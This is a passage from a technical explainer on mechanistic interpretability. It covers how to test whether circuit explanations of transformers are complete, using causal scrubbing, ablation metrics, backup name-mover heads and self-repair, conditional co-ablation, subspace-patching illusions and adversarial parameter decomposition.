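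Chen and colleagues explain part of this pattern by describing circuits as combinations of logic gates. To be sufficient, a circuit needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. For its removal to destroy the behavior, it needs every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. Where inputs add up, both tests require all of them. A circuit that passes both tests therefore contains every input, provided that each gate feeds the output directly, as the analysis assumes. In the example above, the OR gate feeds an AND gate instead, and $\{a,b\}$ passes both tests without $d$.

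The same asymmetry affects how researchers find circuits. Most automated methods start from a normal run, corrupt connections, and keep those whose corruption changes the output. Corrupting a single input to an OR gate changes nothing, because the other input still activates the gate, so these methods miss some or all of the gate's inputs. Alternatively, researchers can start from a corrupted run and restore connections, which finds the inputs to OR gates but can miss inputs to AND gates. Chen and colleagues combine the two procedures and find that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function.

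The incompleteness score is more thorough than the removal test but takes far more computation, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each functional class of heads, and ten sets that a greedy search built one component at a time to maximize the score. The random sets and the classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search reached a score of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's $F(M)$ of 3.56. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The simpler circuit looked clearly worse than the full circuit on random sets and classes, but the greedy search found similarly large scores for both.

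Ten random sets were likely to miss this. Suppose a gap appears only when three particular heads are absent and seven others are present. About one in 1,000 random subsets has this combination, so a sample of ten would include one about 1% of the time. Small scores from random sampling are therefore weak evidence of completeness.

A large score can also mislead, because it may come from a harmful extra component in the circuit rather than a missing one. Niels and Iván, in a critique written for a research training program, imagine a network in which one component does the whole task while two others always output $+1$ and $-1$, which cancel. A circuit made of the first component and the $+1$ component gives wrong answers, so it counts as incomplete, but removing the $+1$ component makes it complete.

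They also point out that a circuit must contain all backup components to score well, which they consider debatable. In the 0.7/0.3 network, for example, both the incompleteness score and the removal test would flag the second path, even though it never decides the sign while the first is intact. Requiring backups makes sense if we plan to disable the behavior by removing the circuit, but it is probably too strict if we only want to know what determines the output on ordinary runs.

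### A worked example in modular addition

These tests are easiest to interpret when the explanation is precise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that $100+20$ gives 7. They then worked out how the network computes the answer.

The network turns each number into angles. For a frequency $w_k=2\pi k/113$, it represents $a$ by $\sin(w_ka)$ and $\cos(w_ka)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers combine the two using identities such as

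$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

Each candidate answer $c$ then receives a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\},$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fitted weights. All five cosines equal 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. A wrong answer may do well at one frequency, but the five waves don't peak together there. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, which leaves 5% as a candidate remainder.

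Nanda and colleagues built two measures from the explanation. They write the output scores as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. To test sufficiency, they keep only the constant term and the waves that the algorithm uses at the five key frequencies, and they call the resulting loss restricted loss. Excluded loss, the removal test, is the loss after they delete the key frequencies and keep everything else.

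In the trained network, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.24\times10^{-8}$. The unexplained waves do affect the output, but on this task they mostly just raise the loss very slightly. Nanda and colleagues ran a related removal test on the MLP activations, where the output layer uses ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, so the rest of the activation alone gave worse predictions than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of $\ln 113\approx4.73$.

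The remainder was much larger earlier in training. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and memorized them before it learned to add pairs it had not seen, a delayed transition called grokking. Excluded loss is measured on the training pairs, where memorization helps, so a low value means the network can answer without the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, excluded loss rose steadily while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. The trigonometric algorithm was forming alongside the memorized answers, so an abstraction containing only the algorithm would have been incomplete. Test loss fell suddenly only later, as the network lost the memorized solution.

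*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the most complete demonstration of such measures is in grokking. It also notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The grokking demonstration depended on knowing five exact frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues caution that their measures are specific to small networks on this one task.

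### Resampling whatever a hypothesis calls irrelevant

Keeping or removing a circuit tests a list of components but not the explanation of what each one computes. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a procedure that tests both at once. It takes a dataset and a hypothesis that matches some of a network's components to variables, and it returns the network's loss after every replacement the hypothesis permits.

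Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component $A$ records whether the first number is greater than 3, $B$ does the same for the second, and $D$ records whether at least one of them is. The third number and another component, $C$, supposedly make no difference. The procedure picks a reference input, say $(5,6,7)$, and works backward from the output:

1. For each component in the hypothesis, it draws another input that agrees with the reference on the matching variable. $A$ can take its value from a run on $(8,0,4)$, because 8 is also greater than 3.
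2. For everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant, it substitutes values from a randomly drawn input.
3. It repeats both steps for the parts that feed into each component, until it reaches the network's inputs.

All these replacements happen in the same run. Redwood's test of one hypothesis, about a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, combined up to 51 different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same.

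The test revealed substantial omissions. Redwood Research found that a standard account of how a two-layer model continues repeated text such as "ABABA" recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The researchers then revised the account to let the attention head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and to let information travel along several paths that the original had treated as irrelevant. This raised the figure to 86%. For the parentheses network, the figure fell from 88% to 72% as the hypothesis became more specific. The modular addition algorithm did better. A commenter on the post tested it with a hand-built version of causal scrubbing and found that the results held up quite well.

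Causal scrubbing can also test whether reconstruction error matters. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes writing an activation as a predicted part plus a residual, and hypothesizing that only the predicted part matters. The procedure then replaces the residual with one from a different input, whereas a local replacement model keeps the original error. This replacement should raise the loss if the original error carried relevant information.

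Redwood Research prefers resampling to zeros or averages because resampled values are values the component actually produces. The appendix gives an example of how the other replacements can mislead. A network normally relies on two modules, but during training it learned to use a third whenever the second is switched off. Setting the second module's output to zero does little damage because the third takes over, so the second looks unimportant. Replacing that output with one from another input does more damage, because the network uses the new value and does not switch to the third module. Resampling therefore shows that the second module matters on ordinary runs, but it does not reveal the backup.

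### How canceling errors hide an omission

Causal scrubbing averages the loss over many inputs, so an omission that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can go unnoticed. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a simple example. A network should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always $+1$ or $-1$. It adds them correctly but then mistakenly adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. A false hypothesis omits the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces that number at random.

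| True last number | Number after resampling | Absolute error before | Absolute error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 2 | 4 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 2 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error after resampling is still 2. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it omits something that changes every answer. The example works only because the network already makes mistakes, so a replacement can improve some answers.

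Checking individual inputs reveals the omission, since the error changes by 2 on half of them. The average squared error would also reveal it here, rising from 4 to 6. But a different omission could leave that average unchanged, so checking individual inputs is safer.

The averaging is deliberate. According to the appendix, matching a model's full behavior would require explaining every source of noise, even in a randomly initialized model that does nothing interesting. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain why a model performs well on average. I find it much less convincing for a claim of completeness, because a component that reverses a few decisions may be what we want to find. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add the details that would change the result most, which is an early form of adversarial ablation.

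Causal scrubbing also misses some omissions. If two features always occur together in the dataset, it can't tell which one a component detects. If the hypothesis treats the whole computation as a single step, the method can't distinguish between two algorithms that give the same outputs.

### Loss recovered and compute recovered

The percentages above depend on a baseline. If $L_M$ is the intact model's loss, $L_T$ the loss during the test and $L_0$ the loss of some deliberately bad alternative, then

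$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_0-L_T}{L_0-L_M}.$$

Redwood computed its baseline by shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs. This gives a higher loss than an uninformed but well-calibrated guess, because the model stays confident in answers that are now arbitrary, and a higher baseline loss makes every explanation look better. According to the appendix, the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses. One author later regretted having thought they knew how to interpret such scores.

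Sparse autoencoder researchers have often used a baseline that is even easier to beat, setting the whole activation to zero. By this measure, the 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. They considered the figure misleading because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

Their alternative is to find how much training compute a comparable model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted. This method gave the one-tenth figure mentioned earlier. The entire increase in loss comes from replacing the activations at just one layer.

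To see how both figures can be true, suppose the intact model's loss is 2.00, its loss with the reconstruction is 2.18, and its loss with zeros is 12.00. Loss recovered is then $9.82/10.00$, or 98.2%. With a baseline of 3.00 instead of 12.00, the same reconstruction would recover only 82%. We can't tell from either percentage whether a gap of 0.18 is large. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also reaches 2.18, then closing the gap took the other nine tenths of the compute.

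Compute recovered is therefore a better guide to how serious the remaining error is. But a figure of 10% doesn't mean that the autoencoder explains 10% of GPT-4's computation, or that the altered model has the same abilities as a smaller one.

### How the replacement changes the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit with several reasonable variations on the original method. The published score was 87%, but some variations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0% because the circuit ranked the wrong name first.

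Ablating connections between components gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole components. Replacing activations with values from another prompt tended to give lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating every token position also tended to give lower scores than ablating only the positions outside the circuit. The version using connections at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed, but its median score was well over 100%.

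The order of the arithmetic also affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the name scores before calculating a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher results. The percentages also varied widely between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands, presumably because the intact model barely preferred either name and the calculation divided by a number close to zero. A circuit with a good average can therefore be a poor description of what happens on many prompts.

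Miller and colleagues argue that there is no one correct ablation method, because the choice of method partly defines the task. They used a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Copying the value from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit using zeros but searched for it using copied values, and their algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

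In the completeness condition, the replacement rule determines which states the rest of the network may take. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences with other names preserves the signal that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass the test without explaining that signal. Seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination of ablation choices, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

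### Statistical tests and new prompts

A score such as 87% has no natural pass mark. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) instead use statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. For equivalence, they check whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on about half the prompts. For independence, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. For minimality, they check whether removing any connection from the circuit has a larger effect than removing one they had added at random.

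The independence test is the most direct test for a remainder. It is stricter than checking whether performance collapses, because a network can fail at a task and still retain some relevant information. But a correlation could also arise because both versions of the network do poorly on the same prompts for unrelated reasons. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is far too confident on half of the prompts and badly wrong on the other half could pass.

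Both tests assume that a circuit has the ideal property and look for evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because there were too few prompts to detect a problem. Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand matched the ideals well. Of the four circuits found in trained transformers, the one for repeated text passed two of the three tests, and one that completes programming documentation passed the minimality test. None of the four met all the ideals, although they were far better than random parts of the network.

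More recent evaluations also test circuits on prompts other than those used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this for the two-name task in GPT-2, and reports how scores change with circuit size. In one comparison, a circuit that an automated method found on ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.07 on those prompts, $-0.41$ on a variant with filler and $-0.62$ on prompts with three people. A circuit found on the filler variant scored 0.33 on the ordinary prompts. The search on ordinary prompts had therefore missed a better circuit, so the first circuit's low score can't be entirely due to the task being too spread out for a small circuit.

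## Parallel and backup pathways

Researchers first described backup components in a language model while studying the two-name task, in which GPT-2 small should end a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Three of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, the name movers, do most of the final copying. They attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise the score of that name. Yet when Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set all three to zero in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

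Eight other heads make up for much of the loss. Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers. Each group looks unimportant as long as the other is there:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Even so, the eight backups account for only about half of the compensation. In the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the lead, before any later component reacts to them. When they are removed, the backups' direct contribution rises by about 1.1, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about 1.2, from $-0.77$ to $0.39$. With the name movers and backups all removed, the model still has a lead of about 1.27, which is half of its original preference for the right name.

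### How networks compensate for damage

Wang and colleagues suspected backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found backup behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays. For middle layers, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the score the answer would otherwise have lost.

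Individual heads show this self-repair on ordinary text too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where the score is that of the correct next token, and the direct effect is what the head itself adds to that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

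Some of this repair happens without another component taking over the removed head's job. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the other 0.7 counts as self-repair under the formula. McGrath and colleagues had seen late MLP layers behave like this neuron, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of the effect to a few neurons, which differed between prompts.

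Rescaling has a similar effect. Before producing its scores, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, and removing a head often shortens the stream. For example, if the correct token scores 10 and one head supplies 0.5 of that, removing the head would lower the score to 9.5. If the removal also shortens the stream by 2%, the smaller divisor raises the score to about 9.7. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

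The name movers seem to have real substitutes. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started moving names. Rushing and Nanda speculate that an earlier part of the network writes a signal that a name is needed, and that many heads can respond to it. In this account, the first head to respond also cancels the signal, so if an experimenter removes that head, the signal remains and a later head responds. They also mention that other heads don't appear to compensate when heads that continue repeated text are removed, so the explanation can't cover every head.

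### Interchangeable inputs

Substitutes behave like the inputs to an OR gate, which ordinary circuit searches tend to miss. To compare OR gates with AND and ADDER gates, Chen and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two attention heads feed one unit. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, the unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ as an AND gate, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ as an OR gate, and $x$ as an ADDER gate, where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ turns negative numbers into zero. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER case, where the second outputs 1.5.

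| Active heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search that corrupts a clean run starts in the top row, where changing one head leaves the OR output at 1. A search that restores a corrupted run starts in the bottom row, where changing one head leaves the AND output at 0. Both searches find the ADDER inputs.

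Many methods make each removal permanent before they test the next connection, and these find one of the two inputs to an OR gate. Corrupting the first head changes nothing, so the method discards it. The output then depends on the second head, so the method keeps it. Testing the heads in the opposite order would keep the first one instead. This partly explains why repeated searches of the same network return different circuits. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients, with all the other inputs intact, find neither OR input.

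To separate the gates, Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the lists of connections they find. Connections that only the corrupting search finds are AND inputs, those that only the restoring search finds are OR inputs, and those on both lists are ADDER inputs. The two lists need to be about the same length, because a longer list includes weak additive connections that the shorter one misses, and the comparison would mislabel these as AND or OR inputs. If removals are permanent, the single OR input that survives the corrupting search also appears on the restoring list, so the rule would misclassify it as additive.

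In the two-name circuit, several of the heads that steer attention away from "John" fed a single backup name mover through an OR gate, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. The ADDER gates, which included the three name movers' connections to the final answer, contributed most to the output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their fuller circuits reproduce the model's behavior about as well as ordinary ones, so the fuller circuits mainly help explain which connections can replace each other.

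### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers knew of this problem long before neural networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A. Suppose two rocks hit a window at the same moment, and each would have broken it alone. The break depends on neither rock, because the other would have caused it anyway. This is called overdetermination, and it also occurs in an OR gate with two active inputs.

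In preemption, the asymmetric case, the first rock breaks the window and the second flies through the empty frame a moment later. The first rock caused the break even though the window would have broken anyway. Removing one rock at a time can't distinguish this from overdetermination, so we also have to look at what each rock did. The name movers resemble the first rock, but not exactly, because the backups already contribute 0.57 to the lead when nothing is damaged.

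David Lewis, who developed the modern counterfactual theory, allowed a cause to act through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. For instance, the window's breaking depends on the first rock's impact if the second rock was by then too far away to hit the same spot in time. Mueller illustrates a problem with chains using a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. Surviving depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. Mueller expects dependence to break down along chains in most neural networks, since information can usually bypass any one intermediate component.

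A circuit search that keeps only components that change the final output can miss how the network builds an intermediate step. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the target instead of the model's prediction. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Tracing every intermediate feature this way would soon make a circuit too large to read, so Mueller suggests including only some of these causes.

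### Removing the main path and looking again

A preempted cause becomes visible once we remove whatever preempts it. Conditional co-ablation applies this idea to every remaining head in turn. Let $z_A$ be the network's output scores after removing a set of heads $A$, let $S$ be the known main heads, and let $u$ be a candidate backup. The effect of removing $u$ is measurable with the main heads present and with them gone:

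$$\delta_u=z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}},\qquad \delta_{u\mid S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}.$$

The candidate's score is the growth in the size of this effect,

$$\mathrm{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change across the whole vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Subtracting the second term matters because a head that is equally important in both conditions isn't a backup.

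Gong and colleagues also prove that some common measurements of the intact model can't reveal a perfectly dormant backup. Their example has output scores

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\left[q+(1-q)\,a_b\right]w,$$

where $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $w$ is the change in the output scores that favors the right answer. A second unit, $n$, affects nothing. Both $b$ and $n$ have activation 1 on a normal run. As long as $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so removing either unit has no effect, and the output's derivative with respect to each is zero. Any method that uses only activations, derivatives and single removals must therefore give $b$ and $n$ the same score. Once $q=0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, and the whole contribution depends on the backup.

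Other measurements of an intact model can still reveal real backups. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers attend to "Mary" even when they barely affect the answer. Ranking heads by this attention identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93. Conditional co-ablation scores 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method on the intact model. Unlike the attention ranking, it doesn't require knowing in advance what a name mover attends to.

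An AUC of 0.941 is also less decisive than it sounds, because backups are rare. The candidates are eight known backups and 133 other heads, and only four of the known backups are among the method's top eight.

The controls are good evidence that the ranking depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the overall change in output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Holding the normalization fixed, so that rescaling could not contribute, raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

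In another test, the experimenters removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so these heads couldn't compensate for the removal. The lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27, with a large spread, for random heads. This suggests that at least some of the selected heads that aren't on the documented list contribute to the repair.

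### How complete is the completed circuit?

Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50, and the full documented circuit scored 0.30. Gong and colleagues calculated these scores only for removing the three name movers together, so the scores don't show how the larger circuit would do on the difficult combinations that Wang and colleagues' greedy search found.

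A lower incompleteness score doesn't guarantee that the method found the right heads. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of those eight heads was a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore compared removing the name movers and the selected heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting leads differed by an average of 0.99 when conditional co-ablation selected the heads and 1.24 when the heads were random. This improvement is fairly small, given that removing all eleven documented heads lowers the lead by only 1.30. The full output distributions matched considerably better with conditional co-ablation than with random heads.

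Nobody has documented backups in other models, so the replications measure damage instead. In eight models from six families, the experimenters removed four heads that continue repeated text, then ten more that the method selected. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as with ten random heads. The average over the families was 6.7 times, but a gradient method that never removes the main heads reached 6.9. The results show that the selected heads matter in other models, but not that conditional measurement is the best way to find them. In a separate test on several groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly (the average rank correlation was 0.12).

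Conditional co-ablation also needs a starting circuit. Starting with one correct name mover identified the backups about as well as starting with all three, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. For an unstudied behavior, researchers must first identify the main path by other means, because there are too many possible sets of heads to try them all.

### A search that found no backup

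Some behaviors have no obvious substitute path. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and nonliving causes. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. They found circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Qwen's circuit contained 1.7% of the model's connections, and the others contained roughly 7 to 13%.

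They then deleted each circuit and searched what was left for a replacement. The best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the 20 strongest connections, the best replacement recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

Corrupting those 20 connections had already reduced the whole model's difference to between 1.4% and 5.6% of normal. That left almost no behavior for a new circuit to explain, so the second search had little chance of finding one. This collapse is the main evidence against a strong backup, because a backup that takes over automatically, as in the two-name task, would have prevented it.

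But a model can collapse in this way even if it has redundant paths. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer had one of the highest scores in the animacy circuits, and a second path could easily depend on the same early processing. This would match the earlier example $b\wedge(a\vee d)$, where removing $b$ stops the behavior even though $a$ and $d$ can replace each other. The type of ablation could also matter. The experimenters replaced activations with ones from the opposite sentence, and such replacements can leave a backup inactive, as in Redwood Research's example of the third module.

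Punzo and colleagues' result makes a compact, automatic backup for this task unlikely, at least in these four models. They say that redundancy could still be spread over a much larger set of connections, or could appear only with different data or a different search objective.

### Activating a path that the network doesn't use

Dormant paths can also make a wrong abstraction look right. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping part of an activation can produce the predicted output by activating a normally dormant parallel path. The swap works even though the part that carries the information has no effect on the output.

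A small network shows how this can happen. The input is $+1$ or $-1$, and a unit $r$ copies it. Another site in the network holds two numbers, $c$ and $d$. The first also copies the input, but nothing reads it. The second is 0 on every input, though the output would respond if it changed:

$$y=\mathrm{sign}(r+3d).$$

On normal runs, $r$ does all the work. Now suppose that an abstraction matches its only variable to the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ at the other site. With base $+1$ and source $-1$, the site holds $(1,0)$ on the base and $(-1,0)$ on the source. Using the same swap rule as in the months experiment, the new value is

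$$(1,0)+\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=(0,-1).$$

The swap has moved part of the difference in $c$ into $d$. Since $r$ is still 1, the sum is $1-3=-2$, and the output becomes $-1$, as the abstraction predicts. The reverse swap also works, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Yet the abstraction places its variable where it makes no difference on any real input, and the computation that produces the answer is entirely in the remainder.

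Swapping the whole site reveals the mistake. The base's $(1,0)$ becomes $(-1,0)$, $d$ stays at 0, and the output doesn't change. It is therefore a warning sign when a swap along one direction succeeds but a swap of the whole site fails. Distributed alignment search could settle on a diagonal like this one because it trains its directions to make swaps succeed.

Makelov and colleagues conclude that a successful swap of part of an activation needs supporting evidence, not that researchers should give up such swaps. In a reply published in 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the word "illusion". They argued that reasonable explanations can meet the same definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated in the experiments. Both sides could accept the whole-site check in this example, but its result can be harder to interpret in a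 real network, where several paths may pass through the same site.

### Does a dormant backup belong in the account?

One can reasonably argue that an abstraction may leave out a backup that never acts on normal inputs. McGrath and colleagues observe that self-repair protects a model against damage that it never suffers in use. They conjecture that this protection might be useful only during training. If the completeness condition permits only changes that real inputs can produce, an abstraction can omit a path that is inactive on all real inputs. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, where its reactions may be accidental. An account of every such reaction would be very long and would mostly describe the effects of the experimenter's interference.

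An account meant for disabling the behavior should include the backups, because deleting the name movers alone barely affects the behavior. For ordinary use, an account can leave out a backup only if it is known to be inactive on normal inputs, and "normal inputs" often means the prompts of a single experiment. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers do move names in more general text, so they are backups only for one kind of sentence. An account of two-name sentences alone can reasonably treat them as minor, but one meant to cover whatever the model might read should include them unless someone has checked a much wider range of text and found them inactive.

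## Methods designed to leave less unexplained

Researchers can also look for omissions while building an explanation, rather than testing for them afterward. They can require a method to account for everything in an existing network, or train a new network that has less to explain.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders imitate a network's activations, and whatever they fail to imitate becomes error. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the network's weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices and a leftover term:

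$$\mathbf{W}=\sum_{c}\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top+\mathbf{\Delta}.$$

Each product $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$ is a rank-one subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activation points along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the directions of different mechanisms can overlap.

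The leftover term $\mathbf{\Delta}$ is the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and $\mathbf{\Delta}$ always add up to the original weights. Like the exact match in circuit tracing, this holds by construction. The method therefore also requires the network to work without $\mathbf{\Delta}$ on every input, and it trains $\mathbf{\Delta}$ to be small.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. A second network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must be kept, and 0 means removing all or part of it should leave the output unchanged. Training pushes these values down so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important.

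To check the estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c$ is 0, its strength is $r_c$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Ideally, the output should stay nearly the same for every combination of $r_c$ values. This is very close to the completeness condition, with the important subcomponents held fixed and everything else free to vary. But varying $r_c$ changes the weights, so it can put the network in states that no input would produce.

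### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues reject the much easier rule that the output need only be preserved when all the unimportant parts are removed at once, because two parts might cancel. Suppose three parts add $+1$, $+3$ and $-3$ to an output. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 1, so the easier rule would count both as unimportant. Removing only the $+3$ gives $-2$, and removing only the $-3$ gives 4. The stricter rule requires the output to be preserved in these cases too, so both parts are important.

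A lookup table would also satisfy the easier rule. For each training input, it would have a component that reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as important only there. One more component, never marked as important, would make the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition uses a single component per input and gets every output right, but anyone could construct it without looking at how the network works.

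For example, take a network that just multiplies its input by 2, and give each of three training inputs its own component with weight 2. The extra component must then have weight $2-6=-4$. On the first input, only the first component counts as important:

| Components present | Total weight | Output correct? |
|---|---|---|
| First only | $2$ | Yes |
| All four | $2$ | Yes |
| First and second | $4$ | No |
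| First and extra | $-2$ | No |

A test that removes either everything unimportant or nothing at all sees only the top two rows.

In practice, a dictionary can come to resemble a lookup table by replacing one general feature with many narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders larger dictionaries, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether they gave it half or four times the standard capacity. This is good evidence that the stricter rule prevents such splitting.

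There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method has to sample. Its predecessor, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), chose the $r_c$ at random and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks with little error. But random choices can badly underestimate the worst case, just as tests on random sets of heads failed to reveal the gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without an adversary, a deliberate search could find removals that made predictions worse than random ones. Their method therefore also searches for harmful combinations by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the $r_c$ to increase the error.

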